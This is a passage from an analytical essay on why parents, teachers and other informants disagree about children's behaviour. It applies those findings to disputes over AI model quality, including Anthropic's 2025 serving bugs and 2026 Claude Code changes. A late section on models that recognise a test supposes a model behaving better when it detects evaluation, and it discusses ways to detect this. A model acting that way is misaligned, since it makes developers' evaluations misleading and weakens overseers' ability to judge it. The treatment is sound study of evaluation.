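Therefore, averaging the reports loses information.

A 2009 laboratory study of preschool children supports the claims about settings, because the children who misbehaved only with a parent tended to be the ones whom only the parent had reported. De Los Reyes, Wang and colleagues tested whether seeing different things is enough to make informants disagree. They randomly assigned 182 students to two groups. They showed some clips of young people displaying social skills to only one group, and clips of neutral behaviour, such as sitting in a chair, to both. Every student then filled in the same 120-item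 checklist of what they had seen. The groups' answers differed by more than three times the usual threshold for a large effect on behaviour that only one group had watched, but hardly differed on behaviour that both had watched.

The result is clean but unsurprising, since people didn't report what they never saw. It shows that different opportunities to observe can cause a discrepancy, but not that they cause most of the discrepancies between real parents and teachers, who also differ in their standards, moods and relationship with the child.

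Good questionnaires are generally reliable, but reliability alone doesn't show that a disagreement is information, because a parent who always exaggerates also gives consistent answers. The argument that it is information therefore depends heavily on whether the ratings predict outcomes.

De Los Reyes, Wang and colleagues cite analyses that used reports from parents, teachers and youths to predict an outcome. The variance that the reports shared in predicting it was only 3 per cent for externalising problems and 1.3 per cent for internalising ones. The researchers infer that nearly all the useful variance is unique to one informant. But the variance unique to an informant also includes that informant's random errors and biases, so we cannot tell from these figures how much of it is useful.

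### Why a difference score is not enough

The obvious way to test whether disagreement predicts an outcome is to subtract one score from the other and correlate the difference with the outcome. Unfortunately this test can succeed when disagreement is irrelevant. Let P be the parent's score and T the teacher's, and suppose that the outcome Y depends on each separately:

Y = aP + bT

Write A for the average of the two scores and D for the difference P − T. Then P = A + D/2 and T = A − D/2, so

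Y = (a + b)A + ½(a − b)D

The difference D has some weight in the prediction whenever a and b are unequal. If the teacher's score is worthless (b = 0), D still appears to predict the outcome because it contains the parent's score. Averaging the two scores in this case loses the information that the parent's score is the one to rely on, which has nothing to do with disagreement.

To show that the disagreement itself matters, researchers have to show that the meaning of one report depends on the other. They can use polynomial regression, which adds the product P × T and the squares of both scores to the equation, or they can group families by their pattern of reports and compare the groups.

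### Studies in which discrepancies predicted outcomes

*Introduction to the Special Section* (De Los Reyes, 2011) describes an early positive result about parental monitoring, meaning how much parents know about where their children go and whom they meet. Parents' and children's reports of it correlated at only .23 to .33. Some parents consistently gave a more favourable account than their children did, and two years later these children reported more delinquent behaviour than children in families without a consistent disagreement. Neither the parents' reports nor the children's predicted this alone. A parent who overestimates what she knows may well miss the early signs of trouble. However, the children provided one of the two reports of monitoring and all the reports of delinquency, so children who are frank about misbehaviour and critical of their parents could produce part of the link.

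Later studies used outcomes from other sources. A 2018 study by Becker-Haimes and colleagues, summarised by De Los Reyes, Wang and colleagues, followed 488 young people in a trial of anxiety treatments. Evaluators who did not know which treatment each person had received judged whether the disorder had gone. Among those who had cognitive behavioural therapy and had described their own symptoms as mild, recovery was less likely the more severe their parents had said the symptoms were. A speculative explanation is that teenagers who see no problem put little effort into therapy that a parent arranged. This is good evidence on an important outcome, although the pattern comes from one of the trial's four treatment groups.

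A 2019 study by Makol and colleagues examined 765 adolescents admitted to a psychiatric unit for acute care. Those whose parents reported much more anxiety and low mood than the adolescents themselves reported were more likely to spend time in locked seclusion and to receive regular antipsychotic medication. When parent and adolescent agreed that the symptoms were severe, the link with these measures was weak or absent, but stays tended to be longer. These results held after the researchers controlled for the number of externalising disorders diagnosed at admission. But staff decide on seclusion and medication, and those who had heard the parent's account may have acted on it. If so, the discrepancy might be a better predictor of how adults treat the adolescent than of how the adolescent behaves.

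Makol and colleagues also studied social anxiety in 127 adolescents, this time with trained observers' ratings as the outcome. A score that allowed for what each informant could see predicted the ratings well, even after controlling for a simple average (a standardised coefficient of .60). The average added almost nothing to that score (.01). Of these results, this one bears most directly on the conclusion that averaging loses information.

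A 2020 study by van der Ende and colleagues conflicts with them. It followed nearly 600 young people to see whether early discrepancies predicted mental disorders in adulthood. Difference scores seemed to predict the disorders, but polynomial regression showed no effect. De Los Reyes, Wang and colleagues criticise van der Ende's team for concluding that discrepancies had contributed anyway. The criticism is fair, but it also makes the study evidence against their own position, because the method they recommend showed no effect. They also object that the study relied on self-reports for both the discrepancies and the outcomes, but that flaw would more often create a false link than hide a true one.

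### Parents, teachers and social skills

The most recent large test is Kim, Bub and Thompson (2025), *Parent-teacher discrepancies in externalizing behavior predicting social skills development in middle childhood*. They took 927 American children whose parents and teachers had both rated their externalising behaviour in third grade, at about age eight, and grouped them by whether each rating reached a borderline score of 60. They then tracked the children's social skills to sixth grade, which teachers and parents rated separately on a scale from 0 to 60.

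| Who reported a concern in third grade | Children | Social skills at the start, rated by teachers | Change per year | Social skills at the start, rated by parents | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 694 | 43.7 | −0.2 | 40.9 | −0.1 |
| Parent only | 61 | 40.2 | −0.4 | 34.8 | +0.1 |
| Teacher only | 128 | 31.9 | +2.1 | 37.6 | +0.2 |
| Both | 44 | 30.7 | +1.0 | 33.3 | 0.0 |

When only the teacher was concerned about a child, teachers' ratings of the child's social skills began almost 12 points below those of children about whom neither teacher nor parent was concerned, a gap of more than one standard deviation. Parents' ratings began only about 3 points below, a little under half a standard deviation. The teacher's concern therefore mostly predicts the teacher's own opinion of the child's social skills.

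A concern in one setting went with lower ratings in the other. Teachers rated the social skills of children whose parents alone were concerned 3.5 points lower than those of the "neither" group. Kim and colleagues suggest that trouble in one setting spreads to the other. But teachers had already rated these children's behaviour slightly worse, though still below the borderline, and that could account for roughly 2.4 of the 3.5 points. This estimate is based on the correlation of −.61 between teachers' ratings of behaviour and of social skills in the whole sample.

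Kim and colleagues found no sign that disagreement between parents and teachers is a risk factor in its own right. Children whose parents and teachers disagreed did no worse than the separate effects of a parent's concern and a teacher's concern would predict. Adding those two effects together predicts a teacher-rated score of about 28 for children with both concerns, and the actual score was 30.7. On parents' ratings, the prediction is about 31 and the actual score was 33.3. Both gaps are within the uncertainty of the estimates. Kim and colleagues note, however, that sorting children into groups may have hidden an effect. A single point on either side of 60 is enough to turn agreement into disagreement.

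Only the children about whom the teacher alone was concerned clearly improved, and only on teachers' ratings. Kim and colleagues think that teachers may have noticed these children and helped them, but regression to the mean is at least as likely an explanation. The researchers selected these children because one teacher rated them badly in one year, and different teachers probably rated them in the following years, so their ratings would tend to improve even if the children stayed the same.

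This study supports the modest claim that a second informant adds information. Becker-Haimes and colleagues offer better evidence for the stronger claim that the pattern of disagreement contains information that the separate reports do not. However, van der Ende's null result makes it unsafe to assume the stronger claim holds for a new outcome.

### The dispute over measurement invariance

Before comparing two informants' scores, many researchers test for measurement invariance, which means that a questionnaire works in the same way for both. The usual starting point is an equation for the informant's mark on one item:

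x = τ + λη + ε

Here η is the child's level of the trait, such as aggression, λ is how strongly the mark depends on the trait, τ is the expected mark when η is zero, and ε is random error. If λ and τ are the same for parents and teachers, a child with a given level of aggression gets the same expected mark from both. If either differs, the item is biased because the expected mark also depends on who answers, and the analyst may drop the item or let λ and τ vary between the groups.

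The technique is clearly useful in admissions tests. If men and women of equal ability tend to answer a question differently, the question is unfair, because sex is irrelevant to the ability. In their 2022 paper on the technique, De Los Reyes and colleagues quote the psychometrician Roger Millsap, who wrote that a measure should work the same way across conditions that are "irrelevant" to what it measures. They object that home and school are relevant to a child's behaviour, so an analyst who deletes the items on which parents and teachers differ may delete the items that show where the child has problems. They list 12 studies that they believe made this mistake, and call for a moratorium on using the technique to study disagreement between informants.

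Measurement invariance testing compares items at equal levels of the trait and allows the levels themselves to differ. If Robby is more aggressive at school in every way, all the items can pass the test and his teacher's total will still be higher than his parents'. So De Los Reyes and colleagues are wrong to suggest that anyone who uses the technique has to treat every discrepancy as a fault. Their own framework also requires researchers to rule out differences of method before they call a discrepancy meaningful, and an invariance test is one of the few direct ways to do so. One of the 12 papers is subtitled "A case for testing measurement invariance in reporter discrepancy research".

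The objection does hold for some items, such as "gets into fights". At the same general level of aggression, a boy will probably get a higher mark from his teacher than from his parents, because there are more boys to fight with at school. The item fails the test for a reason that any clinician would want to know. Deleting it would make teachers' and parents' scores easier to compare, but it would also make the questionnaire less useful.

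De Los Reyes and colleagues overstate their case when they call it "open and shut". Three of their ten pieces of evidence establish only that discrepancies are common, that they occur all over the world and that they occur on every questionnaire, which both sides accept. The case depends mainly on the studies with independent outcomes, and their results are mixed. De Los Reyes and colleagues also concede that any discrepancy probably contains some error as well as information. This is a reason to use invariance tests to find the items that behave oddly and then ask why they do, rather than delete such items automatically or ban the test.

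### The argument applied to AI models

For AI models, the best-supported premise is that behaviour changes with the setting. Wang and colleagues' comparison of the programming interface with the public websites suggests this, as do OpenAI's findings about ChatGPT's memory feature. Developers, users and auditors also see models in different settings, though these partly overlap.

Most benchmarks use few raters, and a crowd's votes can be noisy, so the reliability of these measures is doubtful. Anyone who wants to treat a disagreement between a benchmark and a user survey as information must first show that repeating each would give a similar result.

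The premise about prediction has no evidence behind it, because nobody appears to have tested whether disagreement between developers, users and auditors predicts how a model later behaves. The expert testers who had doubts about the GPT-4o update turned out to be right, but showing that such doubts predict problems would also require a count of the launches at which testers felt uneasy and nothing went wrong. OpenAI has not published such a count.

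A proper test would follow the steps of the triad. Before a series of releases, researchers would record the developer's score and the users' ratings on matched measures of the same behaviour. They would predict in writing that models with good developer scores and poor user ratings will have more failures of a named kind over the next six months than expected from the two scores taken separately. People who had seen neither score would then count the failures. With so few important models to study, the test could detect only a large effect. Until someone runs such a test, the claim that these disagreements carry information about AI models is an assumption borrowed from research on children.

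### When two tests define harm differently

One kind of dispute fits none of the three operations well. Suppose a developer reports that its model gives harmful answers to 3 per cent of risky prompts, and an auditor reports 12 per cent. The developer counts an answer as harmful if it contains instructions that someone could follow, while the auditor counts any answer that engages with the request instead of refusing it. Neither is biased, each gets its own figure again when it repeats its test, and the model may have behaved identically for both.

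Because the two tests are not parallel measures, a researcher following the framework would use compensating operations, where she may average the figures or discard one. The average is 7.5 per cent, which is not the rate of harmful answers under anyone's definition. If she discards either figure, she loses a correct answer to a reasonable question. The 2013 definition of compensating operations does mention differences of method between otherwise sound reports, but it classes them with error, and neither figure here is an error.

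What the parties can do is exchange their transcripts and score each other's. Imagine that they get these results:

| | Developer's definition | Auditor's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the developer's test | 3% | 10% |
| Answers from the auditor's test | 6% | 12% |

Applying the developer's definition to the auditor's transcripts removes 6 of the 9 points between the published figures. The other 3 must come from something else, such as harder prompts, different settings or chance. The split is approximate, because starting from the auditor's definition gives 7 and 2. Only the remainder could be evidence that the model behaves differently in the two settings, so only it needs the tests described above. Psychologists can rarely make this split, because a parent's form doesn't include a recording of the week at home for the teacher to score.

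The definitions may still matter for prediction. De Los Reyes, Wang and colleagues point out that parents and teachers also shape the behaviour they report on, through their rules and reactions. A developer does this far more directly if it trains the model against its own definition of harm. This suggests the hypothesis that the model will improve faster by the developer's measure than by the auditor's, and that the gap between the two measures will widen with each version. Researchers could test this on old transcripts.

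Rescoring cannot settle which definition is right, because that depends on what the model is for. A hospital that wants its chatbot never to discuss overdose methods with patients needs the auditor's figure. A security company whose staff routinely ask about computer attacks would find the developer's figure more useful.

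## Behaviour that changes with the setting

Two informants who apply the same definition may still disagree because the behaviour differs between the places where they see it. Psychologists call this situational specificity. It combines the claim that children behave differently in different settings with the claim that each informant's report reflects the child's behaviour in the setting the informant knows. The first claim can be true without the second. For example, a boy may behave much worse at home than at school, but his parents may be so used to it that they don't report it.

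### Preschool children with their mothers and with an examiner

To test both claims, researchers need observers who are neither parents nor teachers and who watch the same child with different adults. *Linking Informant Discrepancies to Observed Variations in Young Children's Disruptive Behavior* (De Los Reyes, Henry and colleagues, 2009) reports such observations of 327 children aged three to five from low-income American families. About 39 per cent came from a clinic for disruptive behaviour, and another 31 per cent took part because an adult was concerned about them, so the proportion of difficult children was much higher than in an ordinary preschool.

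The observation lasted 50 minutes. The child did a series of tasks with the mother and then similar ones with an examiner, who at first joined in and later pretended to be busy. The tasks put pressure on the child to misbehave, for instance by being frustrating or requiring obedience. Coders who did not know which children had behaviour problems scored 21 behaviours, separately for each part of the session.

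The researchers then looked for groups of children with similar patterns of anger and defiance. Four groups fitted the data best: 153 children were not disruptive, 96 were disruptive only with their mothers, 49 only with the examiner, and 29 with both.

Mothers also answered interview questions about their child's symptoms, and teachers filled in a checklist. A child counted as having a problem according to the mother or teacher if that person reported three or more symptoms. Mothers and teachers agreed hardly more often than chance would predict, with a kappa of .10. For the 288 children with complete data, the mothers' and teachers' reports compare with the laboratory observations as follows:

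| Behaviour in the laboratory | Children | Neither reported a problem | Mother only | Teacher only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not disruptive | 134 | 68% | 18% | 10% | 4% |
| Disruptive with mother only | 86 | 52% | 30% | 10% | 7% |
| Disruptive with examiner only | 45 | 53% | 16% | 20% | 11% |
| Disruptive with both | 23 | 17% | 30% | 22% | 30% |

The reports lean in the predicted direction. Among the children whom only one adult had reported, some were disruptive in the laboratory only with their mothers. Mothers had reported 26 of these children and teachers 9. Others were disruptive only with the examiner, and mothers had reported 7 of them and teachers 9. Behaviour in the laboratory therefore helps to predict which adult will report a child, although with 51 children the difference could be due to chance.

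The link is too weak for a clinician to infer a child's behaviour from a disagreement. Mothers alone reported a problem in 64 children. Of these, 26 had been disruptive only with their mothers in the laboratory, but 24 had not been disruptive at all. Teachers alone reported a problem in 36 children, and just 9 of these had been disruptive only with the examiner. For more than half of the children who were disruptive with only one adult, nobody reported a problem.

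The study may understate the true link. An examiner in a quiet room is a rough substitute for a teacher with a full class, and the teachers' checklist gave rather inconsistent results when teachers repeated it. The mothers' interview and the teachers' checklist also differed in format. Every child saw the mother first, so tiredness or growing confidence could explain some of the difference between the two parts.

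De Los Reyes and colleagues considered whether harsh parenting could explain the results. When they allowed for the quality of each mother's parenting, only two children moved to a different group. Even if harsh parenting had explained the results, the mothers' reports would still have been accurate, because a child whose mother provokes tantrums really does behave differently with her.

A year later the researchers repeated the observation with 292 of the children, and 84 per cent were now in the non-disruptive group. Of the 88 who had been disruptive only with their mothers, 11 still were, 4 were now disruptive only with the examiner, and 73 were no longer disruptive. De Los Reyes and colleagues call the groups stable, which overstates the result, although children who still misbehaved with just one adult usually did so with the same one as before. The number of children with problems fell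 by only about a third on mothers' reports and a quarter on teachers', so some of the steeper drop in the laboratory probably occurred because the children had been through the procedure before.

### Older children with ADHD

In *Reliability, validity, and change over time in disinhibited and disruptive behaviors*, Bierens, Huberts‐Bosch and colleagues (2026) adapted the procedure for ages 5 to 12 and used it with 212 Dutch children with ADHD who were in a trial of diets. Trained coders scored the videos without knowing the child, the treatment or the date of the session.

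The children again behaved differently with different adults. They averaged 15.3 with a parent and 9.8 with the examiner on a scale from 0 to 57, where higher scores mean more problem behaviour. Within each setting, their scores were fairly consistent. After a year, agreement with the first session was .64 for the parent's part and .77 for the examiner's, where 1 means identical scores, even though the children had received treatment in the meantime. The preschool groups looked less stable partly because a small change in behaviour could move a child across a cut-off.

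The evidence that each informant's report tracks behaviour in the matching setting was much weaker. At the start of the trial, parents' ratings of conduct problems correlated at .20 with poor self-control in the parent's part and .06 in the examiner's part, as situational specificity predicts. But teachers' ratings of conduct problems correlated at .24 with poor self-control in the parent's part and only .03 in the examiner's. Lack of variation does not explain the .03, because self-control scores varied more in the examiner's part than in the parent's. Five weeks later the two correlations for teachers were .20 and .19, so the reversal may have been due to chance, but teachers' ratings did not correlate more strongly with the examiner's part on either occasion.

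Most of the correlations between observations and reports were below .3, and the highest was .38. Bierens and colleagues conclude that observers, parents and teachers have related but different views of a child. Kim and colleagues write that support has grown over the past two decades for reading discrepancies as signs that behaviour varies. These two studies are much better evidence that children behave differently with different adults than that a parent's or teacher's report reveals the difference.

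### Claude in August and September 2025

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. Some suspected that Anthropic was throttling the service or had quietly changed the models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Others blamed the users, arguing that their conversations had grown too long or their code too complex, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints*.

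People had reason to doubt these complaints. Users had made similar ones about Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and The Decoder's *Users claim Claude AI is getting dumber, Anthropic says it's not* quotes an employee who said that the company had found no widespread problem and had changed neither the model nor the software that runs it. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote on August 30 that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded, though he was responding to Anthropic's recent admission that a faulty upgrade had degraded Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

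Sam McAllister of Anthropic gave the full explanation on September 17 in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), which described three separate faults in the systems that run the models.

The first, a routing error, began on August 5. It sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version that accepted much longer inputs. At first this affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29 a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on August 31. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The error affected a much smaller share of requests made through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, peaking at 0.18 per cent at Amazon and less than 0.0004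 per cent at Google.

The second fault began on August 25 on servers that use Google's TPU chips. A language model writes by calculating a probability for every next token (a word or part of a word) and then choosing among the likely ones. An incorrect setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in some English answers and some code contained obvious errors.

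The third fault was almost the opposite of the second, because the software sometimes dropped the most probable token from consideration. Anthropic had unknowingly hidden the bug since December 2024 with a workaround for a different problem, and engineers exposed it when they removed the workaround on August 26. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the bug's behaviour. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

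A company and its heavy users can honestly disagree about such faults. If each request had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of going wrong, a programmer who sent 50 requests would have about a one-in-three chance of getting at least one bad answer. But suppose the company ran a 1,000-question test on the same servers, where Claude normally got 80 per cent right and the fault spoiled half the correct answers it affected. The score would fall by about 0.3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance, which typically moves such a score by about 1.3 points. If the fault affected 16 per cent of requests, the score would fall by more than 6 points, which would be easy to see.

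The real errors were correlated, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. One programmer could therefore have repeated problems in an afternoon while a colleague with the same subscription noticed nothing.

Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline. One reason, according to the postmortem passage Willison quotes, is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores only the final result can miss them. The company also lacked a good way to connect complaints with recent changes to its systems. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately suspected the traffic change. McAllister promised more sensitive tests and continuous testing of the systems that serve customers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike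 Hearn, who thought the company relied too heavily on these evaluations and seemed to lack unit tests, which check individual pieces of software against known correct results.

Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic restricts its engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not freely examine many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. The rules protect users, but they also mean that a developer may know least about the failures that affect people who never complain. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it find the bugs.

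The users were right that quality had fallen. Anthropic denies ever reducing quality because of demand, the time of day or server load, so by the company's account, users who suspected deliberate throttling were wrong about the cause. The episode does not show that such complaints are usually right, because companies seldom publish a technical report about a fault that turned out not to exist. The analysis of votes on anonymous models also showed that users can become harder to please while the models stay the same.

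### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The second dispute was about Claude Code, a harness that lets a Claude model read and edit a programmer's files and run commands. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three deliberate changes by the company, one of which contained a bug.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Whom it affected | Internal checks before release |
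|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default | Slightly worse results, much faster answers |
| Removal of old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | Users of the same two models who returned to a session after more than an hour | No fault found |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | No decline found |

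The reasoning effort setting controls how long the model thinks before it answers. Anthropic set the default to high in February, but users complained that Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In March the company lowered it to medium. Its tests had already shown the small loss of quality, so this part of the dispute was about whether the extra speed was worth it. Users could switch back to high, but most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see. The company later called the change the wrong trade-off.

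The second change was meant to save money and time when a user came back to an old session. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, after an idle hour, but a bug made it do so on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier decisions, which made it seem forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the bug also explains a complaint that had looked unrelated. Users were reaching their usage limits too quickly because the system could no longer reuse stored work.

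This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and the staff's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One ran only on the company's internal systems. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the version that customers had. Finding the cause took more than a week.

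In the third change, Anthropic told the model to write at most 25 words between uses of its tools and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline. After more complaints, the company ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines of the system prompt one at a time. One evaluation showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

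Someone who looks at enough evaluations will eventually find a drop of 3 per cent in one of them by chance, although chance is less likely here because the drop appeared in both models. Small drops also take many tasks to detect. An evaluator who gives each version a separate set of tasks needs nearly 3,000 tasks per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 77 per cent correct. Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number.

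By late April some users had cancelled their subscriptions, and Fortune (2026) reported that others felt "gaslit" by the company's response. LeadDev quotes Rajesh Jethwa, a consultancy's technology chief, who welcomed the explanation but pointed out that it came about seven weeks after the first change.

### What one user's logs showed

At the start of April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior AI director at the chipmaker AMD, posted an analysis of her logs on GitHub, the site where Anthropic receives bug reports about Claude Code. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, the data covered 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls (occasions when the model read a file, ran a command or used some other tool).

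Claw Times reports that the average number of times Claude read code before an edit had fallen from 6.6 to 2. Laurenzo also had an automatic check for signs that Claude was stopping too early, avoiding responsibility for a problem or asking for permission to continue. It found none before March 8 and then an average of 10 a day until the end of the month.

Anthropic's later account supports her on the most important points. Claude Code did decline, and the violations began four days after the company lowered the default effort. Her counts were also better evidence than a general impression that Claude had become stupid, because another person could check them.

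The company's account doesn't support her on the date, however. She blamed "the Feb updates" in the title of her post, but the first of the three changes came on March 4. If the decline began in February, it had some other cause, perhaps a change that Anthropic did not identify or a change in her team's work.

Her logs also could not identify the causes. The instruction to write less came after her post, and the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning could have affected only the last six days of March. Of the three changes, only the lower effort setting could explain what she saw earlier in the month, and Anthropic's tests had found that it affected quality only slightly. Perhaps the setting mattered much more on her team's complex projects than on the company's test tasks. Something else may also have gone wrong. Running the same projects at high and medium effort would help decide between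 these explanations. It would also show whether reading fewer files made the finished code worse, which a count of file reads cannot establish.

### Why the same model may not be the same system

In the preschool study, the same child did tasks with the mother and then with the examiner, but the informants in the two Claude disputes often dealt with different systems under one name. In 2025 the fault was in the servers and the software on them. In 2026 Anthropic found its servers and programming interface unaffected, and Willison (2026) concluded that the three problems were in the harness, not the models. An auditor who tested the models only through the programming interface in March and April 2026 would have missed all three and could truthfully have reported that nothing was wrong.

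Situational specificity fits some of these cases better than others. When Anthropic told Claude to write less, the same model behaved differently under a new instruction, like a child whose teacher enforces stricter rules than his parents do. The concept fits the faulty probabilities of August 2025 less well, because the servers were not running the model correctly. That case is more like a boy who unknowingly took a sedative before school on some days. His teacher would be right that he was drowsy, but it would be a mistake to conclude that school was the cause.

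An informant's role is therefore weak evidence of which system the informant saw. Two programmers with the same subscription could have different experiences because one of them had left a session open over lunch. Anthropic's employees used Claude Code themselves, but many had a different build from the public one, so their experience as users may not have matched the public's. The company has promised that more of them will use the exact public version. A user's report is much more useful if it includes the date, the product, its version number and the effort setting. Even with these details, a reader would not have learned of the experiments that Anthropic was running on its own servers.

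An evaluator can look for the cause of a problem by changing one component at a time, as Anthropic did with the lines of its system prompt, but components can interact. According to Anthropic, the instruction to write less caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, so testing it alone with the old prompt might have shown no effect.

Complaint records could also provide a test like the preschool one. If users' reports reflect the system they used, complaints about Sonnet 4 in late August 2025 should have been much more common among Claude Code users than among Amazon's or Google's customers, after adjusting for the number of requests and the kind of work. Equal rates would suggest that many people were repeating what they had read online.

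### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave differently because something in the prompt reveals that it is being tested. Both Claude disputes can be explained without this. The bug that changed when engineers switched on their debugging tools was a software error and did not depend on the model recognising that it was being examined.

Children provide a partial comparison. Bierens and colleagues originally included a third part in which the parent and the examiner were both present, but the children showed so little unusual behaviour that the researchers left this part out of their scales. The children may have controlled themselves better because more adults were watching, although the tasks also differed between the parts. If a model likewise behaves better when it recognises a test, the developer's evaluations will make its behaviour look better than it is, and repeating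 them will give the same misleading result.

Developers can look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, and report them in a system card, the document they publish about a new model. A remark such as "this may be a test" is evidence that the model considered the possibility, but does not alone show that this changed its answer. The absence of such remarks is only weak evidence that the model did not suspect a test, because it may not write down everything that influences its answer. A model may also mistake a real request for a test.

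Another approach is to build evaluations from requests that people have actually sent. This removes many of the artificial details that might reveal a test and gives a better picture of ordinary use. If a model behaves worse on these requests than on an older benchmark, it may have recognised the benchmark as a test, but the difference could also be because real requests are longer, vaguer and about different things. To isolate the effect of recognition, researchers would have to keep the task the same and vary only the signs that it is a test. A change in behaviour would then be good evidence that those signs affected it, at least for that model and that kind of task.

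Real traffic also has limits. Dangerous requests are rare, so a sample of ordinary conversations may contain none of the situations that safety evaluators care about most. Users' follow-up messages respond to an earlier model's answers, and a new model's answers might have led to a different conversation. Privacy rules like Anthropic's also restrict which conversations a developer may use. If the developer can use only conversations that users chose to submit, the evaluation will mostly contain cases where somebody noticed a problem.

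## Reporters who judge the same behaviour differently

Two people can disagree about behaviour they both saw. They may explain it differently, want different things from the assessment or remember different parts of it. In the experiment with 182 students, those who had watched the same clips gave almost the same answers on average, but they did not know the young people in the clips and their answers had no consequences. A mother who has asked a clinic to treat her son knows him and has a stake in the assessment, and a company that has just launched a product has a similar stake in how it is judged.

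### Explanations, aims and memories

In *Informant Discrepancies in the Assessment of Childhood Psychopathology*, De Los Reyes and Kazdin (2005) complained that psychologists had documented disagreement for decades without explaining it. They proposed the Attribution Bias Context Model for assessments in clinics, where informants know their answers may lead to treatment.

Suppose a ten-year-old boy keeps hitting his sister. The model starts with how each person explains his behaviour. People tend to attribute other people's behaviour to character and their own to circumstances, which social psychologists call the actor–observer phenomenon. The boy's mother thinks he is aggressive, while he thinks he is only hitting back. Studies from the early 1980s found this difference between parents and children. A teacher is also an observer, so the model predicts that she will explain the fights much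 as the mother does.

How each person explains the problem affects what they want from the clinic. Someone who thinks the trouble lies in the boy will want him treated, but someone who blames his sister's teasing may not. A 1994 study by Phares and Danforth found that adolescents were less likely than their parents and teachers to want a problem changed, even when they agreed that it existed. In a 2003 study by Hawley and Weisz, more than 76 per cent of groups of a parent, a child and a therapist could not agree on even one problem to treat. The children were more likely than their parents to name a problem in the family.

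Each person then searches memory for events that fit, so the mother recalls fights and the boy recalls provocations. De Los Reyes and Kazdin distinguish quick recall, based on a general impression, from slower recall that checks the impression against particular events. In one of their examples, a parent whose son did not take out the rubbish last week says that he often refuses to do chores. On reflection, the parent remembers that this was his first refusal in a month and that he has been clearing the dinner table regularly. A parent filling in a 120-item checklist has little reason to check each answer against particular events.

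The clinic's purpose can widen the gap. Clinicians collect information about problems, and standard questionnaire items, such as whether a child argues a lot or gets into fights, leave out the circumstances. The mother's view fits this purpose well, but the boy's doesn't. De Los Reyes and Kazdin expect disagreement to be greatest when the informants differ both from one another and from the aim of the assessment. They suggest asking when the child does and doesn't break things before asking for an overall rating. Some clinicians have instead confronted informants with one another's answers, but this produced correlations of only .19 to .52 and may simply have pressured people to agree.

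By 2005, studies done for other purposes had given some support to the separate parts of the model. Its predictions about agreement fit the 1987 review less well. If parents and teachers share an observer's outlook, they should agree with each other clearly better than either agrees with the child, but parents agreed with their children almost as well as with teachers. Parents and teachers see the child in different places, though, which could hide a shared outlook. Agreement was also slightly higher in clinics (.46 on average) than elsewhere (.40), although the model predicts lower agreement in clinics.

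However, the model is largely about who reports more problems, and correlations don't show that. In the comparison of 25 societies, youths reported more problems than their parents did, the opposite of what the model predicts. But those surveys covered the general population, where few families were seeking treatment, so the model doesn't strictly apply to them. A fair test would be to give the same forms to families in treatment and families outside it, and see whether the direction reverses.

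### Depressed and distressed parents

According to the depression–distortion hypothesis, depression makes mothers see their children's behaviour as worse than it is. Most of the research concerns mothers, because they fill in most of the forms.

Several studies have found that the more depressed a mother is, the more her ratings of her child differ from the teacher's or the child's own. Fergusson, Lynskey and Horwood estimated in 1993 that maternal depression accounted for between 1.7 and 16 per cent of the variance in these discrepancies, which corresponds to correlations of about .13 to .40. The most direct evidence in the review by De Los Reyes and Kazdin is a 1999 experiment by Youngstrom, Izard and Ackerman, in which mothers' depression and anxiety both helped to explain why their ratings of their children's negative behaviour and emotions differed from those of independent observers.

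However, at least two studies in the 1980s found no such distortion. Later studies gave mixed results that depended on the child's age or sex, or on whether the mother was depressed or anxious. A 1992 review by John Richters found serious flaws in the methods of the earlier research.

More fundamentally, a depressed mother may be right. Her child may behave worse with her, perhaps because she is irritable or too tired to enforce rules, or the child's behaviour may have contributed to her depression. In either case, her depression would be associated with a large discrepancy between her ratings and other people's, even if hers were accurate. De Los Reyes and Kazdin accept that without a standard for the child's true condition, a link between depression and disagreement cannot show whose ratings are wrong. The comparison with independent observers is therefore stronger evidence than several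 studies that compare mothers with teachers.

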